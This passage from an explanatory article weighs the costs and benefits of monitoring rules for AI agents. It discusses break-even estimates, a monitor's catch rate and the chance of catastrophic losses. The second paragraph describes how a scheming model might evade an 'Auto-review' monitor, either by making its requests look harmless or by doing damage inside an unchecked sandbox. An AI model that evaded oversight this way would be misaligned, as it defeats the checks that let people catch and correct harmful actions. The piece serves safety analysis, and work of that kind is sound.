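A lab that applies the break-even rule may also drop a safeguard too soon. Suppose one of its monitoring rules has caught nothing in 100,000 checks. By a standard statistical estimate, the harmful actions it would catch could still be as common as three in 100,000. At that rate, and at the costs assumed above, the monitoring rule would pay for itself if a typical harmful action cost more than $300. The lab would need many more checks before it could safely conclude that the monitoring rule wasn't worth keeping.

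Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a scheming model, meaning one that strategically hides harmful intentions. Such a model might make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. The 83% catch rate in the break-even example comes from agents that were overeager, and the rate for a scheming model could be close to zero.

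The possible loss would be far larger, however. In September, Amodei warned that misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage within six to 12 months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If a monitor had a 1% chance of stopping a $100 billion disaster, it would break even if about one in 110 billion checked actions would otherwise cause such a disaster. If it had no chance, the lab would do better to spend the money on other methods. Trębacz and colleagues recommend additional kinds of monitoring for this purpose, including reading the model's reasoning.
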